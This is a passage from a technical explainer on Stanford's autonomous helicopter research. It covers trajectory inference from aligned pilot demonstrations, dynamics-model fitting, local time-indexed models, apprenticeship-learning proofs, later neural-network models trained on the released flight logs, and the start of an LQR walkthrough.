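The drift is there because the noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next, and a pilot's position errors are not like that. A helicopter that is 2 m too far north will still be about 2 m too far north a hundredth of a second later. The group logged its flights 100 times a second, so without the drift term, one second of such an error could count as a hundred separate pieces of evidence that the pilot wanted to be there. The model instead gives each demonstration its own offset, which wanders slowly:

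$$\delta^k_{t+1} = \delta^k_t + \omega^{(\delta)}_t .$$

The group used drift terms for position only. Persistent errors in orientation or speed therefore still count as independent noise.

### Advice as an extra measurement

The group also wanted to use what the pilot could put into words, such as the rule that the helicopter should stay in one place while flipping. The model includes such knowledge as another noisy observation,

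$$\rho_t = \rho(z_t) + \omega^{(\rho)}_t ,$$

where $\rho(z_t)$ is some feature of the hidden trajectory and $\rho_t$ is the value that, according to the expert, it should have. For a flip, the feature is the position $p(z_t)$ and the value is zero, so the equation becomes $0 = p(z_t) + \omega$. The computer treats this like a reading from a position sensor that always shows the same spot.

The variance of the noise determines how literally the algorithm takes the advice. It can't be zero, because no helicopter can flip exactly in place. For example, suppose that at one moment of a flip, five demonstrations put the helicopter 2 m east of its starting point on average, and that each has a standard deviation of 2 m. The variance of their average is $4/5 = 0.8$. Leaving aside the dynamics and the drift, the best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance. If the advice has a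 standard deviation of 1 m, the estimate is

$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{0.8} + 0\times\frac{1}{1}}{\frac{1}{0.8}+\frac{1}{1}} \approx 1.1 \text{ m}.$$

With a standard deviation of half a meter, it is about 0.5 m.

### Matching moments

The remaining part of the model is the time alignment. The indices $\tau^k_j$ specify which moment of the hidden trajectory each recorded entry belongs to. Every demonstration starts at hidden moment 0, and from one entry to the next the index advances by one, two or three steps:

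$$P(\tau^k_{j+1}-\tau^k_j = i) = d^k_i , \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

Each demonstration has its own probabilities $d^k_1$, $d^k_2$ and $d^k_3$. The hidden trajectory has twice as many steps as the average demonstration, so an advance of two steps corresponds to the usual pace. An advance of one step means the pilot is flying that part at half the usual pace, and an advance of three means one and a half times the usual pace. Since every advance is at least one step, a demonstration can never pause or move backward along the hidden trajectory.

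In the invented example, the roll starts at entry 4 of the first flight and entry 8 of the second, counting from zero. The first flight can reach hidden moment 12 in four advances of three steps each, and the second can reach it in four advances of one step and four of two. Both rolls then begin at the same hidden moment, which keeps the pilot's one brisk roll intact.

This scheme comes from Listgarten and colleagues, who worked on speech and protein measurements at the University of Toronto. The usual way to align two recordings, dynamic time warping, matches one to the other, so someone has to choose a reference recording and accept its flaws. Their algorithm instead inferred the reference from all the recordings together. The hidden signal also had slightly more than twice the resolution of the data, with advances of one to three steps and separate probabilities for each recording. They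 used the algorithm to align 13 repeated measurements of proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, as well as the ten spoken sentences.

Their hidden signal obeyed no physics. To keep it from jumping about, they could add a penalty of $\lambda(z_{t+1}-z_t)^2$ for each change from one step to the next. The Stanford model contains this as a special case. If the baseline model predicted that nothing ever changes, so that $f(z_t)=z_t$, and there were no bias, the log-probability of each step would be

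$$-\frac{(z_{t+1}-z_t)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

for a single quantity with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the same penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The group replaced the assumption that the signal changes little with the assumption that the helicopter moves roughly as the dynamics model predicts. It also added the bias, the drift and the advice.

### Fitting the model

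The alignment, the hidden trajectory and the amount of each kind of noise are all unknown at the start. If the alignment were known, finding the hidden trajectory would be a standard problem. The reverse is also true, so the computer can alternate between them. It looks for the alignment $\tau$, the step probabilities $d$ and the noise covariances $\Sigma$ (matrices that hold the size of the errors in each quantity and how they vary together) that make the recordings and the advice most probable:

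$$\max_{\tau,\,\Sigma,\,d}\; \log P(y,\rho,\tau;\,\Sigma,d).$$

Abbeel and colleagues give the full procedure in an appendix to the 2010 article:

1. Start from default values. Every covariance matrix is the identity matrix, the three step sizes each have a probability of one third, and every demonstration stretches evenly over the hidden trajectory.
2. Estimate the hidden trajectory with a Kalman smoother.
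3. Update the noise covariances.
4. Realign each demonstration with the estimated trajectory by dynamic time warping.
5. Update the step probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the results settle.

The Kalman smoother in step 2 is related to the filter that tracked the helicopter in flight. The filter could use only the measurements received so far, but the smoother works on a finished recording and makes a second pass from the end back to the beginning, so its estimate for each moment also uses later measurements. The measurements for each moment are the entries from all the demonstrations currently aligned with it, together with the advice. The smoother produces a most likely value $\mu_t$ for each moment and a covariance $S_t$ that expresses the remaining uncertainty. Because the helicopter's dynamics are nonlinear, the group used the extended form of the smoother, which relies on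 linear approximations.

In step 3, the computer compares these estimates with the measurements. Writing $y_t$ for the measurements at time $t$ and $h(\mu_t)$ for what they would be if the estimate were exactly right, the new measurement covariance is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[(y_t-h(\mu_t))(y_t-h(\mu_t))^{\mathsf T} + C_t S_t C_t^{\mathsf T}\right],$$

where $C_t$ is the derivative of $h$. The first term is the average squared mismatch. The second allows for the fact that the hidden trajectory is itself only an estimate. A similar formula updates the noise in the dynamics. As a result, nobody has to decide how much to trust each quantity. If the pilot's flights agree closely in rotation rate but vary in speed, the estimated noise in rotation rate shrinks, and in the next round the hidden trajectory stays closer to the recorded rotation rates than to the recorded speeds.

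Step 4 searches for the best alignment. Even the twelve entries of the invented example allow up to $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ sequences of advances, and a real recording has thousands of entries. Dynamic programming makes it unnecessary to try them all. Let $Q(s,t)$ be the best score obtainable for a demonstration up to entry $s$ if that entry belongs to hidden moment $t$. Then

$$Q(s,t) = \ell(y_s\mid z_t) + \max_{t'\in\{t-1,\,t-2,\,t-3\}}\left[\ell(t\mid t') + Q(s-1,t')\right],$$

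where $\ell$ is the logarithm of a probability. The first term measures how well the entry matches the hidden trajectory at moment $t$, and $\ell(t\mid t')$ how common an advance of that size is. Any path to $t$ has to come through one of three earlier moments, and the computer has already found the best path to each of them. It fills in a table of scores entry by entry, picks the best final score, and traces the path back. For the invented example the table has 12 × 24 = 288 cells. The group shrank the table further by considering only values of $t$ between $2s-C$ and $2s+C$, for a fixed $C$, which stops a demonstration from getting too far ahead of an even pace or too far behind it.

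Step 5 is a matter of counting. If 60% of a demonstration's advances were two steps long, its new $d_2$ is 0.6.

The computer updates the covariances only once before each realignment, because refining them further is of little use when the alignment is about to change. Once the alignment and covariances have settled, it calculates the most likely hidden trajectory, which the controller then uses as its target. The 2010 article presents the method as a way of learning a reward function, although its output is a trajectory. Repeating the inference with new flight data would have taken several minutes, which the group considered too long to wait between test flights.

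### Why the hidden trajectory is averaged out

While the computer fits the noise levels and the alignment, it averages over all possible hidden trajectories $z$, weighting each by its probability, so $z$ does not appear in the formula it maximizes. Statisticians call this averaging *marginalizing out* $z$. Abbeel and colleagues explain that searching for the best trajectory and the best noise levels together has a useless solution with an infinite score.

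The reason is that a Gaussian distribution's peak gets higher as its standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. The peak's height is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 0.4 for a standard deviation of 1, about 40 for 0.01 and about 4,000 for 0.0001. If a hidden trajectory follows the dynamics model exactly, its noise term is zero at every step, so every step sits on the peak and the score rises without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Even a bad match to the pilot's flights lowers the score by only a finite amount, as long as the measurement noise is not also zero. The best-scoring answer would then be a simulated flight that has little to do with the pilot.

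Averaging removes this solution. The averaged score measures how well the possible hidden trajectories explain the recordings overall, so it can never exceed the score of the single trajectory that explains them best. Shrinking the noise in the dynamics no longer raises the score by itself. It leaves only trajectories that follow the model exactly, and if those explain the recordings badly, the score falls.

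### The step without a guarantee

In step 4, the group realigned the flights with the hidden trajectory fixed at the smoother's best estimate. Ideally, this step would also average over all hidden trajectories, but then the alignments would depend on one another. Whether the second flight's roll belongs at hidden moment 12, for example, would depend on the hidden trajectory there, which would depend on where the other flights' rolls were placed. The score would no longer split into separate terms for neighboring entries, so dynamic programming would not work. Abbeel and colleagues say they have no guarantee that fixing the trajectory optimizes the original score, though it worked very well in their experiments.

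The fitting could go wrong in the two-roll example if the first estimate of the hidden trajectory is a blur with two half-rolls. Dynamic time warping might then match the first flight to one half-roll and the second flight to the other, and further rounds might not undo the mistake. Listgarten and colleagues roughly aligned their protein measurements beforehand so that the fitting would reach a good solution. When one pilot repeats the same airshow routine, the recordings probably start out close enough for the even stretch in step 1 to provide this rough alignment.

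Listgarten and colleagues averaged exactly over all possible alignments and fitted a single best hidden signal. The Stanford algorithm instead keeps a single best alignment and averages over hidden trajectories. The Kalman smoother is well suited to this because it can handle a hidden trajectory that has a dozen state variables and must obey a dynamics model.

### Choosing the flights

The pilot flew each maneuver or airshow about ten times. The group gave the algorithm only the reasonably good demonstrations, typically about five. Abbeel and colleagues give no criterion for the choice, so it seems to have been a matter of judgment.

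Someone had to choose which demonstrations to use, probably because the model assigns them all the same measurement noise $\omega^{(y)}$ and so cannot treat one flight as less reliable than another. Gaussian noise also penalizes large errors heavily, which gives a badly flown demonstration a lot of influence. If five flights scatter evenly around the right position and a sixth is 12 m away, a plain average moves by 2 m. The drift term would absorb some of that error if it built up slowly, but it would not absorb a botched entry into a maneuver or a roll that the pilot abandoned halfway. A person who leaves out such a flight is already supplying information about what the pilot intended.

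### What the advice added

For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, the group added the advice that the helicopter should stay in place. For the first airshow, it also specified that the loops, stall-turns and split-S should each lie in a vertical plane, as should the knife-edge (a pass with the helicopter on its side), and that the hurricane should lie in a horizontal one. The equation for a plane is

$$c = N^{\mathsf T}p(z_t) + \omega ,$$

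where $N$ is a vector at right angles to the plane and $c$ fixes the plane's location. Coates and colleagues compare these hints to what an instructor would tell a novice pilot. They say nothing about speed, rotation or the controls, all of which still had to come from the demonstrations.

In overhead plots of the two loops in the airshow, the pilot's loops wander sideways, while the inferred trajectory stays close to a single vertical plane and still obeys the helicopter's dynamics.

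Seen from the side, the inferred loops are also rounder and more alike than the pilot's. Abbeel's 2011 lecture slides, *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, describe the inferred trajectory as much closer to an ideal loop, even without prior knowledge. This is probably because the pilot's loops bulge in different places, so the bulges partly cancel, while the dynamics equation keeps the result flyable. Pilots aim for round loops, and the roundness did not come from the advice given to the algorithm, so this is the best evidence that the algorithm recovers something the pilot wanted but did not quite fly. The group shows the rounder loops in plots but does not measure their roundness. Coates and colleagues also posted animations of the aligned demonstrations on the project's web page, with the inferred trajectory shown as a white helicopter flying among them.

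### The tic-toc

The tic-toc was a more demanding test than the loops, because a loop can look better on a plot without being easier to fly. Hand-written targets for the tic-toc had failed repeatedly, but the helicopter successfully flew the trajectory inferred from the pilot's demonstrations on the first attempt.

A tic-toc trajectory is hard to write by hand because the angles, the timing of the collective, and the resulting movement all have to be right together, while each of the pilot's tic-tocs already contains a combination that works. When the helicopter is exactly tail-down, its rotor gives no lift, as in the vertical part of a flip. As the helicopter rocks to one side of vertical, positive collective gives some lift, and on the other side negative collective does. If it swings 30 degrees to either side, only half the thrust points upward even at the ends of the swing. For the helicopter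 to keep its height on average, the thrust there therefore has to be more than twice the helicopter's weight, and it has to reverse direction in between. Meanwhile, the larger, horizontal part of the thrust throws the helicopter forward and then back.

The successful flight differed from the failed attempts in more than its trajectory. The failed attempts used the 2006 method, with its single dynamics model. The successful flight used local models, fitted to each part of the maneuver from the aligned demonstrations, and a controller that recomputed its plan during the flight. Flying the inferred trajectory with the old model and controller would have isolated the trajectory's effect, but the papers do not report such a flight. Still, the group blamed the failures on the difficulty of writing a feasible trajectory, and the contrast between repeated failure and immediate success is hard to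 explain if the trajectory made no difference.

### Mistakes that the pilot makes every time

The whole method depends on the pilot's errors being different in different flights. Suppose that at some point of a maneuver the pilot's position in flight $k$ is

$$\text{recorded}_k = \text{intended} + c + e_k ,$$

where $e_k$ varies at random from flight to flight and $c$ is an error that the pilot always makes. Averaging $M$ aligned flights reduces the random part to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If that is 2 m, five flights bring it down to 0.9 m and a hundred to 0.2 m. The constant error $c$ stays the same however many flights there are.

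The dynamics equation cannot remove a mistake that the pilot repeats, because anything the pilot actually flew is physically possible. The drift term also does not help on its own. If the helicopter slides 3 m downwind in all five demonstrations, the slide fits the model either as five separate drifts or as one hidden trajectory that slides downwind. The single trajectory will usually be more probable, so the algorithm will treat the slide as intended.

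The advice can correct such an error. In their earlier abstract, Coates and colleagues describe using prior knowledge to remove known flaws in the expert's flying, such as position drift during flips. Once the model includes the advice that a flip stays in place, a hidden trajectory that slides becomes improbable, and the model attributes the movement to the five drift terms instead. But this works only for flaws that somebody has noticed and can express as an equation. The rhythm that human pilots tend to fall into during chaos would be harder to correct, because a pilot may repeat it in every flight and the absence of a rhythm is much harder to specify than a fixed position. The group avoided the problem by building its chaos from demonstrations of flips.

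Using several pilots would also help, because they probably have different habits. According to the announcement *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, Garett Oku "and other pilots" flew the airshow routines, but the papers describe demonstrations from a single expert. The algorithms find what the selected flights have in common, adjusted for the dynamics and the advice. The announcement says they could discern the ideal trajectory the pilot was seeking, but this is true only to the extent that the pilot has no consistent faults.

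Errors in the baseline model recur from flight to flight. Before alignment, the recordings of the first airshow show only that the model's vertical acceleration is wrong by roughly 1g to 2g during the first 40 seconds. After alignment, the errors from different flights line up, which makes their size at each point of the routine clear. An error that appears at the same place in every flight is unlikely to be due to chance, so the computer can correct for it the next time the helicopter reaches that point.

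## How did the system learn how the helicopter responds?

The alignment exposed errors in the baseline model. To fit this model, the group recorded about 20 minutes of flight in which the pilot moved each stick in abrupt steps, so that the response to each control was easy to identify. The group did this only once because it could reuse the model for each new maneuver.

### Predicting accelerations

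The model uses the helicopter's current state and controls to predict its acceleration along three axes and its rotational acceleration about them. The axes are fixed to the helicopter's body and point forward, right and down. The computer adds up the accelerations over time to get velocities and rotation rates, then adds those up to get position and orientation.

In this frame, position and compass heading drop out of the problem, since a rotor works the same way at either end of a field. Gravity does depend on which way up the helicopter is, but its size and direction are known. For the axis that points down through the helicopter's belly, the model is

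$$a_z = A_z v_z + g_z + C_4 u_4 + D_4 + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a_z$ is the acceleration along that axis, $v_z$ the velocity along it and $u_4$ the collective. The first term is drag, which slows the motion in proportion to its speed. The second is the component of gravity along the axis, which is 9.8 m/s² when the helicopter is upright, zero when it is on its side, and −9.8 m/s² when it is upside down. The third is the rotor's thrust, and $D_4$ is a constant offset. Only $A_z$, $C_4$ and $D_4$ have to come from flight data.

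If $D_4$ is small and a helicopter hovers upright at a collective of 0.5, the equation predicts that it will hover inverted at about −0.5, even if all the data came from upright flight. This is why five minutes of upright flying could produce a model good enough for the flips of 2006. Coates and colleagues thought it reasonable to try such a model on aerobatics without any aerobatic data, though they expected it to be relatively inaccurate.

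The equation for rolling is similar but has no gravity term:

$$\dot\omega_x = B_x\,\omega_x + C_1 u_1 + D_1 + \text{noise},$$

where $\omega_x$ is the roll rate, $\dot\omega_x$ the rate at which it changes and $u_1$ the left-right cyclic control. If the pilot holds the stick still, the roll rate settles at a constant value. For the model used in the engine-off landings, Abbeel and colleagues list $B_x=-5.74$ and, for drag on forward motion, $A_x=-0.05$. With no other input, the helicopter would therefore lose half its roll rate in 0.12 seconds, but it would take 14 seconds to lose half its forward speed.

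### Why accelerations and not changes in velocity

CIFER, the industry's standard software for modeling helicopters, fits linear equations that predict changes in velocity along the helicopter's own axes (the body frame). Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng showed in *Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters* that such equations model inertia poorly. If a helicopter flying forward at 10 m/s starts turning at 90 degrees per second, a tenth of a second later it has turned 9 degrees but is still moving in nearly its original direction. Measured along its new axes, its forward velocity is 9.9 m/s and its sideways velocity is 1.6 m/s. The sideways velocity has changed as if a force of 1.6 times the helicopter's weight had pushed it, although no sideways force acted.

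This apparent acceleration is the product of the forward speed and the turning rate, and a linear equation can't contain a product of two state variables. The acceleration model avoids the problem by predicting only the effects of real forces and leaving the turning of the axes to geometry:

$$v_{t+1} = R(\omega_t)\,(v_t + a_t\,\Delta t).$$

The matrix $R$ converts a velocity from the helicopter's old axes to its new ones, and it follows directly from the rotation rates.

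The model leaves out several effects that the group knew about: the controls affect one another's axes, drag grows more nearly with the square of speed, and the rotor blades flap up and down as they turn. The group tried extensively to include blade flapping and the effect of rotation about one axis on rotation about the others. Other researchers had found that both improved their helicopter models, but neither made the Stanford simulations more accurate. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues suggest that the fast-spinning rotor may account for most of the helicopter's resistance to rotation, so that the distribution of mass in the body matters little.

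### Fitting one step or several seconds

Each unknown coefficient is either multiplied by a known quantity or added on its own, so linear regression can find the values that minimize the squared error in the predicted accelerations. This takes less than a second, but it minimizes the error only one step ahead, and a controller has to plan over many steps.

Suppose two models each get the acceleration wrong by 0.5 m/s² at every step of a tenth of a second. The first model's error is always in the same direction, while the second's alternates between upward and downward. Their one-step scores are equal, but after two seconds of simulation the first model's velocity is off by 1 m/s and its position by about a meter, while the second model's position is off by about 5 cm.

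Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng therefore also fitted models to minimize

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\|\hat s_{t+h|t}-s_{t+h}\right\|^2 ,$$

which they call the lagged criterion. Here $\hat s_{t+h|t}$ is the state that the model predicts $h$ steps ahead when its simulation starts from the true state at time $t$, and $s_{t+h}$ is the state the helicopter actually reached. They used a horizon $H$ of 20 steps, or two seconds.

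Simple regression can't minimize this sum, because each simulated state depends on the coefficients through all the simulated states before it. Their algorithm instead simulates with the current coefficients, then treats the simulated states as fixed numbers and solves an ordinary least-squares problem for better coefficients. It moves the coefficients part of the way toward the new values and simulates again. The procedure seemed to converge within 30 rounds. With 800 seconds of flight data, it took an hour and 20 minutes, compared with about five minutes for CIFER.

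They tested the models on separate flights of two helicopters, the XCell Tempest and a larger Bergen Industrial Twin. In two-second simulations, the lagged criterion consistently gave better predictions than one-step fitting for both linear and acceleration models. An acceleration model fitted with the lagged criterion did best overall. Its advantage came mostly from the Tempest data, which included varied flying such as circles. The Bergen had mostly stayed near a hover, where linear equations are a better approximation.

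For the 2006 maneuvers, the group used two-second simulations to decide which terms the equations should contain, but set the coefficients by ordinary regression. By 2010, Abbeel and colleagues had found that the lagged criterion improved control in some experiments, but that least squares was often accurate enough. They also noticed that the lagged criterion typically produced larger coefficients. A likely reason is that noise in the measured states generally pulls regression coefficients toward zero.

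### What the twelve numbers leave out

The baseline model worked well in hover, inverted hover, forward flight and funnels, but had errors of up to 3g in aerobatics. Abbeel and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated equations might have removed some of this error, but they believed the main problem was that the model's state held too little information. The state described the helicopter as a rigid body and included nothing about the surrounding air.

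Two helicopters can have the same velocity, orientation, rotation rates and controls but different accelerations. Suppose both are level and motionless, with the same collective setting. One has hovered on the spot for ten seconds, in its own downward stream of air, while the other has just arrived at speed and stopped, so it still has the extra lift of undisturbed air. Any formula based only on those quantities, however complicated, would predict the same acceleration for both and so be wrong about at least one.

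This also explains why the model did well in some maneuvers but not others. In steady flight, the air settles into a pattern that depends on the helicopter's speed, so the model can account for it using the current velocity. For the funnels, Abbeel and colleagues could account for the extra lift at higher speed by adding one term, proportional to speed, to the vertical equation. During a flip or a tic-toc, the air never settles, and the lift depends on where the helicopter was and what its rotor was doing a moment earlier.

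The general solution is to give the model a memory, for example by including past states and controls among its inputs. The group decided against this because they would have had to choose how far back the memory should reach, and they would have had too little data for some kinds of flight. Such a model can also contain hidden quantities that the measurements do not reveal or the controls cannot influence, and these may be unstable.

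### Elapsed time as a substitute for the air

The group's simpler solution relied on the helicopter flying a known routine. Whenever the helicopter reaches the top of the second loop in the airshow, it has just flown the first loop and the climb into the second, so the air around it is in roughly the same condition each time. The computer needs to track only how far through the routine the helicopter is, not the condition of the air.

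The group therefore fitted a separate local model for each moment of the target trajectory. The local models have the same equations as the baseline model but different coefficients. To fit the model for time $t$, the computer runs a regression on the time-aligned demonstrations and gives each data point, recorded at time $t'$ along the trajectory, the weight

$$W(t') = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

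The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall off, and the group typically chose between one and two seconds.

| Distance in time | Weight, $\sigma$ = 1 s | Weight, $\sigma$ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 1 s | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 2 s | 0.018 | 0.37 |

With a one-second bandwidth, a data point half a second away has a weight of $e^{-0.25}\approx 0.78$, and a point two seconds away has a weight of $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$. Without time alignment, the wrong data would get the largest weights.

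Abbeel and colleagues credit 1988 work on robot arms with the idea of tying a model to a point on a trajectory, but note that this work did not align and combine data from several runs.

A more accurate method would also have given more weight to data points whose state and recent history resembled the helicopter's. Those weights would have changed with every new state, so the computer would have had to redo the regression during the flight. This would have been far too slow, because the controller used the model about 52,000 times a second. The group used weights that depended only on time, which were known before takeoff, so it could compute all the local models in advance.

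The bias term used to infer the target trajectory corrects only the average error in acceleration at each moment. Control also depends on sensitivities, such as how much the acceleration changes when the controller adds collective. The baseline model may be wrong about these too, so the local models re-estimate them. The group fitted the local models afterward to save computing time, because they would have made little difference to the alignment.

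Each local model is fitted to very little data. With a one-second bandwidth, the weights add up to the equivalent of about 1.8 seconds of flight per demonstration, or 9 seconds from five demonstrations. The flights also resemble one another, which makes some coefficients hard to determine. For example, if the pilot held the collective at 0.6 through this stretch every time, no regression could separate the effect of the collective, $C_4u_4$, from the constant offset $D_4$. The group therefore pulled each local model's coefficients toward those of the baseline model, so that they differ from the baseline only where the demonstrations provide evidence for a difference.

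Elapsed time can substitute for information about the airflow only while the helicopter stays near the target trajectory and on schedule. If a gust pushes it several meters away, it may miss a wake that it flew through in every demonstration. Wind also differs from flight to flight, so elapsed time can't account for it. The simulator used the same local models as the controllers, so it would not have revealed these weaknesses. Abbeel and colleagues report that the controllers flew almost perfectly in simulation, but only real flights could show how good the models were.

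### Learning from the helicopter's own flights

After each autonomous flight, the group could add the recording to the data, refit the model, compute a new controller and fly again. Refitting the model and computing the controller took only seconds, so the group could repeat the process several times on one tank of fuel, which lasted about eight minutes.

Abbeel and Ng had studied this loop mathematically in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005). At the time, the leading algorithms with guarantees for learning an unknown system deliberately steered it into unfamiliar states until the model was accurate everywhere the system could go. Exploring this way could crash a helicopter. Even exploration by a human pilot had destroyed one of the group's aircraft. The pilot had moved the sticks through their extreme ranges to collect data, and the strain made the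 rotor head break apart in the air.

Abbeel and Ng proved that a demonstration can replace deliberate exploration. Their procedure is:

1. Record a teacher performing the task a number of times, and estimate the teacher's average total reward.
2. Fit a dynamics model to all the data collected so far.
3. Compute the best policy according to that model.
4. Run the policy several times on the real system. If it scores nearly as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise add the new data and return to step 2.

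Every policy in this procedure is the computer's best attempt at the task. The theorem states that, with high probability, the final policy scores at most a chosen amount $\alpha$ below the teacher. It also bounds the number of rounds by a polynomial in quantities such as $1/\alpha$, the length of the task and the size of the state space. The policy is compared with the teacher only by the reward function, which must be known beforehand.

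### Why the proof works

The proof depends on a result called the Simulation Lemma. Suppose that a task lasts $H$ steps, with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ per step. Suppose also that a policy has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ of staying among situations in which the model's predicted probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones. The model's estimate of the policy's total reward is then wrong by at most

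$$H^2\epsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}.$$

A model can therefore judge a policy well without being accurate everywhere, as long as it is accurate where that policy goes.

With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate in the situations the teacher visits, so it predicts the teacher's score correctly. Suppose this score is 100. The computer then picks the policy with the highest predicted score, which must be at least 100 because the teacher's policy is among the candidates. If the prediction is 105 and the real helicopter scores 60, the model was badly wrong about the new policy. By the lemma, that policy must have visited situations that the model predicts poorly, and the flight has just recorded data from them.

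Each failure therefore provides data from situations where the model is inaccurate. The failures eventually stop, because a limited number of visits to any situation is enough to make the model accurate there. The policy then performs about as well as the model predicts, which is at least about as well as the teacher.

However, the new data must not make the model less accurate along the teacher's path. This is the harder part to prove for systems like the helicopter, in which all situations share the same few coefficients. Abbeel and Ng consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses all the later data. Wrong coefficients fit the teacher's data much worse than the true ones do, and on average they also fit any further data worse. The chance that they ever make up the initial gap by luck shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows.

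Abbeel and Ng point out that even poor demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states that a good policy would visit. Their proof uses the demonstrations to learn how the system behaves in those states, and the policy comes from optimization.

Like Abbeel and Ng's 2004 theorem, this one requires far more demonstrations than is practical. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, their formula gives about 15 trillion demonstrations, with a tolerance of about a tenth of the highest possible score and a 5% chance of failure. The group used a few minutes of flight and, as of the 2006 paper, had never needed more than three rounds. The theorem also does not guarantee that the policies tested along the way are safe. Abbeel and Ng relied on experience for that, since none of the dozens of policies they had flown had jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had done before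 the crash.

### The assumption that fails

The proof assumes that the model is correct for some setting of its coefficients. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues call this assumption "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopter, because the baseline equations do not model the air.

Suppose that one unit of collective produces 20 m/s² of upward acceleration in a hover but 24 m/s² in fast forward flight (invented numbers). The baseline model has only one coefficient for both. If the pilot demonstrates fast flight, the regression gives about 24, which is right for the pilot's path. If the computer's flights then add an equal amount of hovering, the coefficient moves to about 22. The new data have made the model worse in fast flight, which should not happen according to the proof. The model is also still wrong in a hover, and more data of the same kind will not fix it.

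The local models probably made this failure less serious. Each has to be accurate for only a few seconds of one routine, and data from a hover a minute earlier get almost no weight.

Abbeel and colleagues report that the loop worked very well in practice. On its first autonomous attempt at the first airshow, the helicopter had an RMS position error of 3.29 m. Adding flight data to the local models reduced this to 1.75 m. The target trajectory stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the dynamics model and the controller computed from it, unless the weather was more favorable. The group does not report the wind on the two flights or the number of rounds between them.

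The autonomous flights were also useful because the computer flew nearly the same path each time, whereas a pilot's demonstrations scatter around the intended path. Each flight therefore added data from the states in which the next controller would operate. Refitting the model could also correct for modest changes in the aircraft and some effects of wind.

### Later models trained on the released flights

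The group believed from experience that the model's state was missing something, but it published no experiment that distinguished missing information from badly chosen equations. It did, however, publish the flight logs others needed to investigate this. Garett Oku flew the Synergy N9 for these logs on 6 August 2008. They record the pilot's controls, the raw sensor readings and the estimated states during flights that include gentle sweeps of the controls, circles, loops, flips, tic-tocs, aggressive freestyle flying and the maneuver called chaos.

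In *Deep learning helicopter dynamics models*, Punjani and Abbeel (2015) trained a neural network on this collection to predict the helicopter's acceleration from the last half second of flight. In their presentation, they summarize the reasoning as "similar trajectories have similar dynamics" and cite the 2010 article for it. The network uses recent flight data in place of measurements of the air, as the earlier method used the time index, but it no longer requires the helicopter to fly a fixed routine.

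The network consists of rectified linear units, whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then increases linearly. Such a network applies a different linear model in each region of its input, and training determines both the regions and the models. The Stanford system had used the time index to decide where each linear model applied.

Punjani reports in *Machine Learning for Helicopter Dynamics Models*, a Berkeley master's thesis, that the network reduced the RMS error in predicted acceleration by an average of 58% compared with the previous best methods. Acceleration along the up-down axis was the hardest to predict, and the error there fell by 60%. That fits the group's diagnosis, because changes in the airflow through the rotor mainly affect its thrust, which acts along this axis.

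The result does not settle the matter, because the network had both a memory and more flexible equations than the Stanford baseline. Punjani and Abbeel also compared it with a linear and a quadratic model that used values from earlier moments. The network outperformed both, so memory in a simple formula was not enough to match it. A half-second history also shows how the helicopter has just been accelerating, which a model can use to correct any error that persists for a moment, whether from the helicopter's own wake, the engine or the wind. The logs of these flights contain no wind measurements, as *Multi-Step Prediction of Dynamic Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) notes.

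Menda, de Becdelièvre and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly in *Scalable Identification of Partially Observed Systems with Certainty-Equivalent EM* (2020). They added hidden variables to the helicopter's state to represent the surrounding air. Nobody had measured these variables, so their algorithm had to infer them from the recorded motion. It alternates between finding the most likely history of the hidden variables under the current equations and adjusting the equations to fit that history. The resulting model predicted the helicopter's acceleration better than Punjani and Abbeel's network.

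This is good evidence that the twelve numbers left out something that changes over time and affects the helicopter's motion. The evidence that the missing quantity is airflow is less direct. Menda and colleagues call their hidden variables fluid states, but they had no measurements of the air to check them against. The variables could also reflect other unmeasured quantities, such as changes in rotor speed or the bending of the blades.

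## How did the controller fly the maneuvers, including chaos and landings without engine power?

The controller used the target trajectory and local models to turn each new estimate of the helicopter's state into four control settings, which the later Stanford system did 20 times a second. The group computed the settings with extensions of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), as it had in 2006. Slides for a University of Washington robotics course show the 2006 helicopter under the heading "LQR in Action".

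### Working backward from the end

LQR requires the next state to be a linear function of the current state and the controls, and the cost (the negative of the reward) to be a sum of squared terms. In the Stanford lecture slides *Linear quadratic regulator*, Lall describes two competing aims: keeping the errors small and keeping the control inputs small. A large input removes an error quickly but also adds to the cost.

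Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hovering helicopter is $x$ meters from its target height, and that the controller can change this error by any amount $u$ in one step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t .$$

Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and any error $x$ left at the end adds $x^2$. The calculation starts with the last decision. With one step left, the controller should choose the $u$ that minimizes $u^2 + (x+u)^2$, which is $u=-x/2$. This halves the error, and the total penalty from that point on, including the penalty for the present error, is $x^2 + \tfrac14x^2 + \tfrac14x^2 = 1.5x^2$.

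This total is the *cost-to-go*, the lowest possible cost of the rest of the flight from a given state. With two steps left, the controller can use it in place of the costs of all later steps. It minimizes $u^2 + 1.5(x+u)^2$, which gives $u=-0.6x$. Adding the current error's cost, $x^2$, gives a new cost-to-go of $1.6x^2$. With three steps left, the controller should remove 62% of the error, and this figure hardly changes when more steps remain.

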